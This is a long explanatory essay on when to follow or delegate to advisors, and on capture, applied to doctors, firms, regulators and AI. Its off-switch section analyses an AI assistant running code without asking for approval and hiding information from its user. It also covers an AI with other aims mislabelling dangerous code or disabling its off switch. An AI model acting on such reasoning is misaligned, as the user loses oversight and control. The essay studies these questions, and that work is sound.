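The less experienced doctors did better with the AI than they had before. Once they no longer had it, neither group was significantly better or worse than before the trial. The less experienced doctors were learning on the job during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them did few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a moderate decline to a slight improvement.

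Pedersen and colleagues point out that their study and the Polish one measured different things. When the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Regular use might make doctors less attentive on days without AI, and this effect might fade once they stop using it.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes that explanation less convincing. One centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, half of them examined without AI. Unaided detection did not decline over time, even though AI was in regular use in the other rooms. But the study covered only one centre, and doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years.

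None of the three studies randomly assigned some doctors to regular AI use and others to none. A trial could assign doctors this way for several months and then compare how well the two groups performed unaided. Without such a trial, the drop in Poland is a reason to keep measuring doctors' unaided performance, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the drop.

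## Whether to take advice or hand over the decision

Many people in these trials would have done better to let the AI decide. Handing over a decision can change little, because a principal may already approve whatever his advisor proposes. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. For instance, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose.

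### When approving everything is rational

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects look alike to anyone who has not investigated them, and at least one would be a disaster. Each party has some chance of learning what all the projects are worth, and can raise that chance by working harder.

Suppose a firm's owner would earn $1 million from his best project and an average of $800,000 from his manager's favourite. If he has learned nothing about the projects, he approves whatever she proposes, because choosing one himself risks disaster and choosing none earns him nothing. She then has real authority, although he could overrule her at any time. He does so when he knows enough to identify his best project.

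An uninformed owner still has some leverage if the manager can prove what she knows. If one of the projects she might want would lose him money, he can refuse to approve any project until she proves that hers is not the losing one.

The risk of being overruled gives the manager less reason to investigate. Suppose her favourite project is worth 1 to her and the owner's favourite is worth 0.2 to her, and that learning the projects' values with probability e takes effort that lowers her payoff by e²/2. She then chooses an e equal to what she gains by knowing the values. If the owner is informed half the time and can overrule her, her knowledge matters only in the other half, so she gains 0.5 and e is 50%. If she has the right to decide, she gets 1 whenever she knows the values. When she doesn't know them, she relies on the owner's suggestions, which are worth 0.1 to her on average, so she gains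 0.9 by knowing and e rises to 90%.

| Chance the owner is informed | Chance the manager is informed if he can overrule her | Chance the manager is informed if she decides | Owner earns by keeping the decision | Owner earns by handing it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| 25% | 75% | 95% | $700,000 | $772,500 |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | $700,000 | $770,000 |
| 75% | 25% | 85% | $800,000 | $792,500 |
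| 90% | 10% | 82% | $908,000 | $818,000 |

An owner with no information of his own loses nothing by handing the decision to his advisor, since he would have approved her proposal anyway. An owner who is informed half the time does better to hand it over, because the advisor then finds many more good projects. An owner who is nearly always informed should keep it. Aghion and Tirole similarly predict that principals will keep decisions about the activities they know best, and delegate decisions that matter little to them or that they can trust the subordinate to make.

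The owner's right to overrule the manager can also discourage her from sharing what she knows. When the owner is informed half the time, she would rather he knew less, because his choice is worth 0.2 to her, while her own investigation gets her 0.5 on average. So she has a reason to hide facts that would help him investigate. If the decision were hers, she would share them, since his suggestions could only help her.

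An owner who keeps the right to decide may want to promise a manager that he won't interfere, but he will be tempted to break the promise whenever he knows better. Aghion and Tirole suggest that he can make the promise believable by supervising too many people to check them all, or by building a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. He can also let the manager start projects without approval and keep a right to stop them that is costly to use, so that he uses it only when the loss from letting a project continue is large.

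Following an advisor every time can also be rational for someone who fears blame. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models a person who minds being wrong less if the AI was wrong too. Suppose there are two possible states, one with a prior of 60%, and she identifies the true state 80% of the time from her own evidence. Her payoff is 1 if she is right, −1 if she and the AI are both wrong, and −3 if she alone is wrong. If the AI is just under 75% accurate, she combines its advice with her own evidence and is right about 81% of the time. If it is just over 75% accurate, she follows it every time and is right only about 75% of the time. The slightly more accurate AI is better for her but worse for anyone who depends on her being right.

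### Handing over or listening

In the earlier budget example, the owner lost about 0.031 by taking the manager's advice but only 0.01 by letting her decide, even though she gave every project 0.1 million too much. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that delegation can beat advice in a broad class of such problems, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

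Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, compares the two for every size of bias in the example. If b is the bias and N is the largest number of messages the advisor can credibly use, the principal's expected losses are

handing over: b²

taking advice: 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

| Bias | Taking advice | Handing over | Handing over with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
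| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Delegation uses all of the manager's information, but her decisions overshoot what the owner wants by a constant amount. Halving a small bias cuts the loss from delegation to a quarter but only roughly halves the loss from advice. At a bias of 0.25 or more, her advice conveys nothing. The owner still does better by letting her decide than by deciding alone if the bias is below about 0.289, but above that he should keep the decision.

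The cap in the last column limits the manager to 1 − b. With a bias of 0.1, she can give a project at most 0.9. She gives that amount to every project that needs more than 0.8, which is right for those projects on average. Projects that need less than 0.8 still get too much, as before. The best cap falls as her bias grows, and at a bias of 0.5 she has no discretion left. The owner must know her bias to set the right cap.

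The owner must also be unable to take the decision back. If he could, he would correct her figure, and they would be back to vague advice. Ottaviani notes that blindly following an advisor amounts to handing over the decision. But blind trust protects a client only if the advisor thinks all her clients are equally trusting. If half of them correct for her exaggeration, and she cannot tell which, she exaggerates by 0.2 instead of 0.1. Those clients subtract 0.2 and learn the exact figure, while the trusting ones lose 0.04 instead of 0.01.

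#### When listening does as well or better

The case for delegation weakens if the principal doesn't know which way the advisor leans. Suppose the manager is equally likely to want 0.25 too much or 0.25 too little. If the owner knew which way she leaned, her advice would be useless. Because he doesn't know, he can't correct for her bias, and she can credibly say whether the need is "low" or "high". He then chooses about 0.31 or 0.69 and loses 0.048 on average, compared with 0.063 if he hands her the decision.

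The advantage of delegation also disappears in many yes-or-no decisions. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, study decisions such as whether a bank should approve a mortgage that a loan officer recommends. The principal can't slightly adjust a recommendation to accept, so he either follows it or ignores it. Whenever the advice is informative, it leads to the same decisions as delegation. If the principal has evidence of his own, advice is strictly better than delegation, because the advisor can report how strong her evidence is and he can weigh it against his.

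*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) gives an exact test for yes-or-no decisions with two states. Delegation is strictly valuable only if the advisor's choice would depend on what she finds and the principal would make the same choice as her after seeing each possible finding. The patient discussed earlier prefers surgery once the probability of an aggressive tumour passes 37.5%. Suppose his family doctor would operate above 20%. Her examination leaves the probability at either 63% or 10%, so they agree in both cases and he can let her decide. If her examination could instead leave it at 25%, she would operate in that case even though he would not want surgery.

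In Xu's application, the better-informed party is a human. An algorithm informs both an agency and a social worker, but the social worker also knows things the algorithm doesn't and may avoid investigations because they are burdensome. Requiring a human to always make the final decision can then lead to worse decisions than the algorithm would make alone.

An advisor who chooses what to learn may also learn less that is useful to the principal if she hands him the decision. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2019) model an expert who can study what is best for himself, what is best for the principal, or some mixture. If he will make the decision, he learns only what is best for himself. If he has to persuade the principal, he may have a reason to learn things that are equally useful to both, because she discounts advice based on what is best for him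 alone.

#### Keeping only a veto

As a compromise, the owner can let the manager propose an amount and keep only the right to reject it. Suppose a rejected project gets nothing. If she always asked for 0.1 more than the need, a request for 0.15 would reveal a need of 0.05, and the owner would rather spend nothing. She therefore has to be vaguer about small projects. In one equilibrium, she asks for 0.1 if the need is below 0.1, for 0.3 if it is between 0.1 and 0.2, and for 0.1 more than the need otherwise. The owner approves all these requests, but he loses 0.0107 on average, slightly more than the 0.01 he would lose without a veto.

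Dessein likewise found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputes this with a model in which the veto does better. Garfagnini and colleagues explain that the threat of a veto in Marino's model can stop even a slightly biased agent from proposing some low-quality projects. They also cite work by Mylovanov in which a principal gets the best achievable outcome from a veto by carefully choosing the fallback, which is what happens after a rejection. The value of a veto therefore depends heavily on the fallback. In the budget example, the fallback is spending nothing, which is a poor one for most projects.

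### An advisor that shares the principal's aims

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an advisor with the same aims as the principal can still have reason to bypass him. It builds on the off-switch game, an earlier model in which an AI assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch it off. In the earlier game, the person knows everything the AI knows, and the AI is unsure what she wants, so it never loses anything by waiting for her decision. In the newer game, each can know something the other doesn't.

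In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The table shows what both of them get if the code runs.

| | Code made for 1.0 | Code made for 2.0 |
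|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the AI always waits for approval and can't describe the code. On version 1.0, running it is worth an average of −1, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, the average is 2, so she approves. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The user and the AI do better if the AI runs code made for 1.0 without asking and waits for approval only when the code is for 2.0. The user then knows that any request for approval is for 2.0 code. She refuses if she has version 1.0, where the code would crash her computer, and approves if she has version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest of any pair of strategies. But she cannot refuse in half the cases, including one where the code fails and her payoff is −1.

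This conflict arises because a request both gives the user control and gives her information about the code. If the AI asks every time, she keeps full control but learns nothing about the code from being asked. If the AI could describe the code, it could ask every time and they would get (3 + 5)/4 = 2, so she would have both full control and the best outcome.

#### What more information does

Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can make every decision without loss, even if neither knows the full state. An AI that can report everything it sees can therefore always let the person decide. If the person can instead tell the AI everything she knows, it never needs to ask her to decide.

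Between these extremes, giving either party more information never lowers the joint payoff if both play optimally. Here more informative has roughly Blackwell's meaning, with noise added to each party's observations separately. But extra information can make the AI ask less often. In a variant of the file example, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code:

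| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version, the AI should always ask. She approves only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the AI should run code A without asking and ask about code B, which she refuses only on version 1.0. The payoff rises to 4/3, but the AI asks half as often. If it had to ask every time, the payoff would be 7/6, so she would still gain from seeing the whole number, but less.

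Letting the AI communicate more can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct a case in which an AI with only one possible message, which conveys no information, always defers. With two possible messages, it almost never defers. With three, it can report everything it has seen, and it can again always defer.

These results assume a user who understands what a request implies. In another example, an action is worth the following amounts, and the user decides from her own observation alone, ignoring what the AI's request reveals:

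| User's observation | AI sees A | AI sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell only whether her number is 3, she approves whenever it isn't. The AI prevents the worst mistakes by switching itself off when it sees B, and the average payoff is 1/2. If she can see the exact number, she also refuses when it is 2, because the action is then worth −1/2 on average. The AI's best response is then to ask in every case, and the average payoff falls to 1/3. If she had known that the AI would ask only when it saw A, she would have approved when her number was 2, and the average payoff would still have been 1/2.

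An AI with the user's aims may thus have a reason to keep such a user less informed. Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) find in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant may also hide information to simplify a decision for someone who makes more mistakes when she sees everything. If both sides play optimally, they can always reach the best outcome with an assistant whose overall strategy hides nothing. In practice, a user who catches an assistant hiding something can't tell from this alone whether its aims differ from hers or whether it hid the information for her benefit.

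### How much to give up for a veto

In the cases so far, the user knows that the AI shares her aims. Garber and colleagues add that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person wants, so even a policy that maximizes it may not be best for her. This is a reason to value control beyond its effect on the payoff.

In the first file example, a rule that the AI must always ask costs the user 0.75 per decision if it shares her aims. Suppose there is a probability q that it doesn't, and that such an AI would do damage worth 20 per decision if it could act without asking. If she would spot and refuse a fraction d of its harmful requests, the rule is worth keeping when

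q × d × 20 > (1 − q) × 0.75

If she would catch every harmful request, she should keep the rule once she thinks the chance that the AI has other aims is above 3.6%. If she would catch only one in ten, the threshold rises to about 27%. A user who approves nearly everything has a formal veto that gives her little protection, like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed owner. The rule also fails if the AI can run code or disable its off switch without permission.

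Before giving up the veto, she should therefore try to get a description of the code that she can check. With an accurate description, always asking yields 2 if the AI shares her aims, more than the 7/4 she could get by letting it act alone. Keeping the veto then doesn't worsen her outcomes, whatever she believes about the AI's aims. Garber and colleagues assume that approving a request takes no effort. If each request instead reduces her payoff by c, always asking is worth 2 − c. Letting the AI run code made for 1.0 without asking is worth 7/4 − c/2, because it then asks half as often. Always asking is better when c is below 0.5.

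If her attention is scarcer than that, she can give up the veto where mistakes do little harm. In the file example, she can lose at most 1 from code made for 1.0, but code made for 2.0 can crash her computer, a loss of 5. If the AI decides how to label the code, though, an AI with other aims could label dangerous code harmless and run it without asking. She therefore needs a way to enforce the limit that doesn't rely on the AI's label, such as running the code where it can't crash her computer.

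## How dependence differs from capture

A user who lets an AI assistant run code without asking may soon find that she can't manage her files without it. She depends on it because she would decide worse without it. It has captured her only if it repeatedly steers her decisions toward its own interests or those of a sponsor, such as the company that built it. Philosophers have written mostly about dependence, and scholars of regulation mostly about capture.

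### When relying on an expert is rational

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) points out that people believe many things without having the evidence for them. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer, for instance, but he has not done the research, and life is too short to check every such belief. He argues that a layman's belief can still be rational if the layman has good reason to think that an expert has good reason for it. The layman's evidence is then that the expert has made the necessary inquiries.

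Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layman can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are any good. He can check one expert by asking others, but he then relies on them instead. Experts also rely on each other. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

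Hardwig allows one exception, which is that a layman may refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He thinks such suspicions matter more to laymen than to other experts, who can test a biased argument for themselves. He also says that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than the layman's own, but this is true only if the exception doesn't apply. The urologist who calls 90% of slow tumours aggressive knows far more than her patient, yet he does worse by following her than by deciding alone.

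The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a more exact test. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out Raz's answer as three conditions:

1. The person would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to her if she followed the authority than if she did not.
2. On this matter, acting on those reasons is more important than deciding for herself.
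3. The authority bases its directives on those same reasons.

Raz was writing about commands, but his conditions are also useful for judging advice. The first resembles the test for dependence, and the third excludes an advisor who serves her own ends. Suppose the urologist who calls 40% of slow tumours aggressive does so because she earns more by operating. Her patients average 82.6 on the earlier scale, compared with 76 without advice, so she meets the first condition. She fails the third because her income is not one of her patients' reasons for having surgery.

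Raz later added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, through an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter. Kirby argues that Raz needs this requirement to show that people can obey an authority while relying on their own judgment, but that it conflicts with other parts of his political theory. Placani also criticizes it in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The requirement is demanding for a principal choosing an advisor, because an advisor could serve the principal perfectly and still fail it if the principal had no way to find that out.

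The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extends Raz's argument from action to belief. She argues that if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself, the authority's belief should replace my own reasons rather than be added to them. Replacement would have helped the radiologists who counted the same shadow on an X-ray twice, but it can also waste information. Suppose a tumour is equally likely to be aggressive or slow, a specialist identifies it correctly 80% of the time, and the patient has independent evidence that is right 70% of the time. If the specialist says "aggressive" and the patient's evidence agrees, the probability that the tumour is aggressive is 90%. If his evidence disagrees, it is 63%. A patient who wants surgery only if that probability is above 75% should therefore use both the specialist's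 judgement and his own evidence.

Other philosophers object that good results are not enough to justify authority. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that my doing better by obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason for her to have authority over me. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses Scott Hershovitz's objection that Raz's test allows a rational, expert dictator to be legitimate, and finds it stronger than the objection that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may command.

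Philip Pettit's theory of freedom suggests a similar objection to advisors. For Pettit, a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in his choices, even if she never uses it. The usual example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. An honest urologist whose patient could never detect a lie has some power of this kind. His average score is 91 whether or not anyone could catch her lying, so her power, if it harms him, does not do so by making his decisions worse. It is also not capture, because she has not used it. Pettit's theory suggests putting a check on her, such as a second opinion or the right to change doctors. A patient can have both and still depend on doctors for everything he knows about his tumour.

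### How firms can capture a regulator

A regulatory agency decides on the public's behalf, but the firms it regulates often know the facts best. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view and shield them from hostile laws. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that it shows only what one interested observer expected.

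The economist George Stigler treated capture as normal. He argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit, for example by keeping out competitors. His examples included occupational licensing and state limits on the weight of trucks. He also thought scholars should infer a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss reject that inference because almost any rule benefits somebody, so scholars who look for winners will nearly always find some.

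In Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's 1991 model of how a firm might influence an agency, a legislature relies on the agency to discover the firm's costs. The agency can prove what it finds or hide it, but cannot forge evidence. Suppose the firm can provide a service for $8 million but could plausibly claim to need $10 million. If the agency discovers the true figure and stays silent, the firm gains $2 million. Favours such as future jobs have to be discreet, so suppose each dollar the firm spends on them is worth only 50 cents to the officials. The firm can then offer favours worth up to $1 million to the officials. The legislature can outbid the firm by paying the agency at least that much for proof of low costs. It can also reimburse the firm's actual costs more closely, which makes the agency's silence worth less to the firm but also gives the firm less reason to keep its costs down.

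Firms can also gain influence by giving an agency too much information. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how firms can flood an agency with technical material that it has to consider and that other groups lack the resources to answer. Suppose an agency has 1,000 hours to prepare a rule, and firms submit 50 studies that take 15 hours each to assess. Those studies take up 750 hours, leaving 250 for everyone else's evidence and the agency's own research, even if every study is accurate. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, argues that when firms dominate the information an agency receives, it can adopt the policies they favor even though its officials want to protect the public.

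Officials may also come to think like the people they regulate, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. According to Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Kwak proposes that this happens because officials identify with the industry, defer to its high-status executives, and want to avoid conflict with people they meet face to face. Engstrom objects in *Corralling Capture* that this begins to look like the ordinary marketplace of ideas, in which some ideas win over others. For example, an official might agree with a bank because its argument was good.

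### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss think that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too readily. They define it as a result or process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. To establish capture, they say, a researcher should:

- offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
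- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that an industry had a motive and benefited from a decision is not enough to prove capture. In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. Economists later attributed this to established broadcasters who wanted to keep out competitors. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter report that a closer look at the records found no sign of improper influence by broadcasters. Listeners and manufacturers had supported the decision too. Wallach adds that the broadcasters themselves were divided, and that some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

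An agency may also side with firms because they are right, or because it has no better source. Moss and Carpenter cite the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who models regulation in fields so complex that officials must get their information from business. Officials pursuing the public interest can then make decisions that favour industry, and the public may still be better off than if the government banned the activity or left it unregulated. Wallach doubts the model's assumptions that an agency could learn the effects of regulation by spending enough and that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do.

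Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Suppose a rule would bring the public benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, a net gain of 40. If the industry's influence reduces that gain by 15, the public is still 25 better off than with no rule, and Carpenter and Moss call the capture weak. If it reduces the gain by 50, the public is 10 worse off, and the capture is strong. They suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare. Abolishing a weakly captured rule would eliminate the remaining gain of 25. It might also give the industry what it wanted, since firms today often use their influence to weaken regulation.

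These standards protect agencies from careless accusations, but hardly any case could meet them. Carpenter and Moss say the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled US airlines' entry into routes, perhaps comes closest, but they admit that proof is hard to find even there. They also accept that requiring proof of intent may cause researchers to miss some capture. Acting on weak evidence of capture has worked out well in some cases. Wallach notes that the looser theories of the 1970s helped bring about the deregulation of air travel, trucking and long-distance calls, which is generally agreed to have benefited the public.

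Requiring intent makes sense for assigning blame, but it is less useful to a principal deciding whether to keep following advice. If training has left a chatbot with a tendency to recommend its developer's products, users lose as much as if the developer had planned it. For the principal's decision, a repeated shift toward the advisor's or sponsor's interests matters more than its cause, although proof of intent would make it easier to rule out chance.

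### The case for presuming capture

Shapiro would reverse the burden of proof in some cases. Many US regulatory laws require an agency to protect the public as far as is reasonable, given the costs and other considerations. He argues that regulated firms usually want the weakest rules they can get, so an agency that consistently adopts what they propose has probably not been protecting the public as far as it could. He would therefore presume capture unless the agency or the firms showed that the agency's choices were the best it could make under the law.

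This avoids having to prove what happened in private meetings and places the burden on the people who have the records. Engstrom's review of the field gives this approach some support, though he is sceptical of most claims of capture. He finds little solid evidence that interest groups capture agencies in the classic way, and notes that concentrated interests often lose. But he adds that researchers may have been looking in the wrong place. They have mostly studied rulemaking, where the law requires some openness, while decisions about whether to prosecute a particular firm are much harder to observe.

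How much consistent agreement proves depends on how often an independent agency would have agreed. Suppose one agency in five is captured, and a captured agency accepts the firms' proposals 90% of the time. If an independent agency would accept half of them, then after ten acceptances in a row the odds of capture are

(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 89 to 1

or about 99%. If an independent agency would accept 85% of them, the same record raises the probability only from 20% to 31%. An agency might accept that many because the firms know what it will approve and don't bother to propose anything else. As with the owner who rationally approved whatever his manager proposed, a long run of approvals can mean very little.

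Firms also do not always want weak rules. Wallach points out that the tobacco company Philip Morris lobbied for federal regulation in the 2000s, and suggests it may have wanted to keep out new competitors. Shapiro's test could still detect such influence, since the government would be adopting the firm's proposal, but his reason for suspicion would not explain it.

The best-known example on Shapiro's side is the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010. He considers it a clear case of capture, but this is disputed. Wallach describes research by Christopher Carrigan, who accepts that some officials took bribes and lavish gifts but finds that the public broadly supported the agency's emphasis on producing oil. On this view, the agency was doing what voters and legislators wanted. Shapiro himself says that the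 agency's legal duty to promote drilling deterred it from regulating strictly. The disagreement is partly about the facts and partly about what to call the failure.

Wallach worries more broadly that an accusation of capture can end an argument that ought to continue. The accuser can dismiss anyone who defends a policy as a tool of the industry, without having to show why the policy is bad. A presumption would make this worse unless the accused had a realistic way to rebut it.

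### Reasonable choices that add up to a loss

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for suspicion even without capture. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work and cooperation. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them productive and content. That reason weakens if AI does most of the work and the government depends on taxes from AI profits instead.

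Competition then pushes people to hand over more decisions. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI systems decide faster and better. People stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, so they become less able to take the decisions back. Companies that profit from the change can use their money to influence politics and public opinion, weakening the institutions that might have slowed it. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

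This could happen even if every choice passes Raz's first condition. Suppose each of 100 business owners gains 3 by letting an AI make her decisions, but each time one of them does so, all 100 lose 0.05 because people have a little less influence over the economy. Each owner is 2.95 better off if she hands over her decisions, whatever the others do. But if all 100 do it, each gains 3 and loses 5. An auditor who examined any one arrangement would find a satisfied owner and an honest, accurate advisor.

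The conclusion depends on the size of the shared loss. If that loss were 0.02 instead of 0.05, every owner would end up 1 ahead. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the shared loss will be large, but they do not measure it. Their argument also depends on AI replacing people in almost every role and on governments failing to coordinate, though they explain why coordination would be difficult. They acknowledge that people might stay rich, or become richer, while losing influence. Someone who cares only about living standards might accept that outcome. Pettit's theory gives a reason to object, since people would live well only as long as systems they could not check kept providing for them.

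They mostly describe dependence that people can no longer escape. This dependence need not involve capture, but it would make any later capture much harder to correct.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

A principal who presumes capture wrongly loses good advice, at least for a while. One who wrongly presumes good faith suffers from bent decisions until he finds out. If those losses are L₁ and L₂, and p is the probability of capture, he should presume capture when

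p > L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

Suppose L₁ is 20. If he can soon discover capture and replace the advisor, L₂ might be 30, and he should presume capture only if its probability is above 40%. If he could never undo the damage, L₂ might be 980, and the threshold would fall to 2%. This is the best argument for being suspicious of arrangements that would be hard to reverse, and it doesn't depend on capture being common.

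Refusing advice can also do permanent harm. A man with an aggressive tumour who distrusts every surgeon may wait until an operation can no longer save him. That harm raises L₁ as well, so the threshold may go back up. Suspicion can also stop people from learning. In the experiment described earlier, a warning that ChatGPT was biased made people keep more of their mistaken beliefs.

If the presumption leads to dismissing the advisor, L₁ is large. If it leads to keeping a second source of advice, some staff who can do the work unaided and a contract that the principal can end, L₁ is the expense of those precautions, which a low probability of capture can justify. It therefore seems right to divide the burden of proof. Anyone who proposes an arrangement that would be hard to undo should have to show that it is safe, or else make it easier to undo. Anyone who wants to remove a useful advisor,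 or accuses it of capture, should have to produce evidence that an independent advisor would have acted differently.

This division also addresses part of the argument from gradual disempowerment. Case-by-case accusations would miss the problem because no single case looks bad, but a rule about reversibility can apply to the total, such as how many hospitals in a country could still read scans if their AI systems stopped working.

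### Four cases

Dependence and capture can occur together or separately. For example, four urologists might each know exactly which kind of tumour every patient has, but two of them might exaggerate because they earn more by operating.

| What the urologist tells patients | Average with her | Average alone | Depends on her? | Captured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tumour each patient has | 91 | 76 | Yes | No |
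| Calls 40% of slow tumours aggressive | 82.6 | 76 | Yes | Yes |
| Calls 90% of slow tumours aggressive, and patients believe her | 72.1 | 76 | No | Yes |
| Only what patients already know | 76 | 76 | No | No |

The urologist who calls 40% of slow tumours aggressive improves her patients' decisions overall, but to judge capture we should compare those decisions with the ones patients would have made if she had used the same knowledge honestly. They would then have averaged 91, which is 8.4 more than they average with her biased advice. Because they still average 6.6 more than they would alone, her case resembles what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. The case of the urologist whose patients average 72.1 resembles strong capture, and those patients would do better to ignore her.

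Dependence also varies with the alternatives. The patients who average 82.6 would average 83.8 with the honest family doctor. If they can see him instead, they no longer depend on the urologist, which removes the best argument for keeping her.

People can come to depend on an advisor whose advice hasn't improved. Suppose patients who are used to hearing "aggressive" forget that most tumours are slow, and would now choose surgery without advice. Their average without advice falls from 76 to 70. With the urologist's advice they average 72.1, which is now better than having none, so they depend on her even though her advice is as bad as before. An advisor who argues that people would do worse without her therefore has a weak defence if she helped to make that true.

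A principal may even choose to tolerate some capture. Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, models an industry that can sway an agency partly by giving it useful information. The prospect of influence gives the industry a reason to produce more information. Suppose a legislature's loss is the squared error in the agency's rule, which averages 0.09 if the industry contributes nothing. The industry's information reduces the loss to 0.01, but its lobbying also makes the rule 0.2 too lenient, which adds 0.04. The legislature is still better off, with a loss of 0.05. It could reduce the loss to 0.01 by appointing officials who start out 0.2 too strict, because lobbying would then move them to the right position. Tai likewise finds that the principal prefers an agent who is open to this kind of influence but initially more hostile to the industry than the principal is. However, the legislature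 may appoint the wrong officials if it misjudges how far lobbying will move them.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

The same distinctions apply to people who check AI companies from the inside. Suppose several companies let outside evaluation organizations place staff in their offices, with much the same access as employees. The evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish their own reports. A company cannot veto a report, but it can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

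The principal is anyone who uses the reports to make a decision, such as a government considering whether to restrict a model. The evaluators are its advisors, and the companies might gain from distorting the advice. Outsiders can see little of what happens inside an AI company, so such a government probably depends on the evaluators. The evaluators in turn depend on the companies for access, but neither dependence shows capture.

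Several other signs would look suspicious but prove little. An evaluator might publish a favourable report because the model is safe. A company might black out a paragraph because it describes a security weakness, or hire an evaluator's employee because she is good at her work. Carpenter and Moss say that similar signs in regulation, such as staff moving between agencies and the firms those agencies oversee, make capture plausible but are far from proof.

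Evidence of capture would be stronger if the evaluators' public reports repeatedly differed from their findings, always in the company's favour. If redactions regularly removed criticism that contained no confidential information, or if a company cut an evaluator's access after a harsh report and milder reports followed, that would also meet most of Carpenter and Moss's requirement for intent and action. If evaluators softened their reports because they had come to like their colleagues at the company, readers would still be misled, but the case would not meet that requirement because the company need not have intended it.

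The agreed scope deserves as much attention as the redactions. A company that helps set the scope can influence what the evaluators discover, as the prosecutor could by choosing which tests to order. The evaluators could then report every finding honestly and completely, and the public might still hear nothing about the most important risks. A narrow scope could have an innocent explanation, such as a shortage of staff. It would be much more suspicious if the company had kept the evaluators away from the areas where its own tests had gone badly.

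## How to test an advisor for capture

To test for capture, a principal needs evidence that would look different if the advisor were independent. He can gather it in seven steps:

1. Write down his own interests before he hears any advice.
2. Choose what to compare the advised decisions with.
3. Find cases in which the advisor or its sponsor would gain from a decision that is worse for him.
4. Measure how good the decisions are in those cases and in the rest.
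5. Change the facts and see whether the advice changes.
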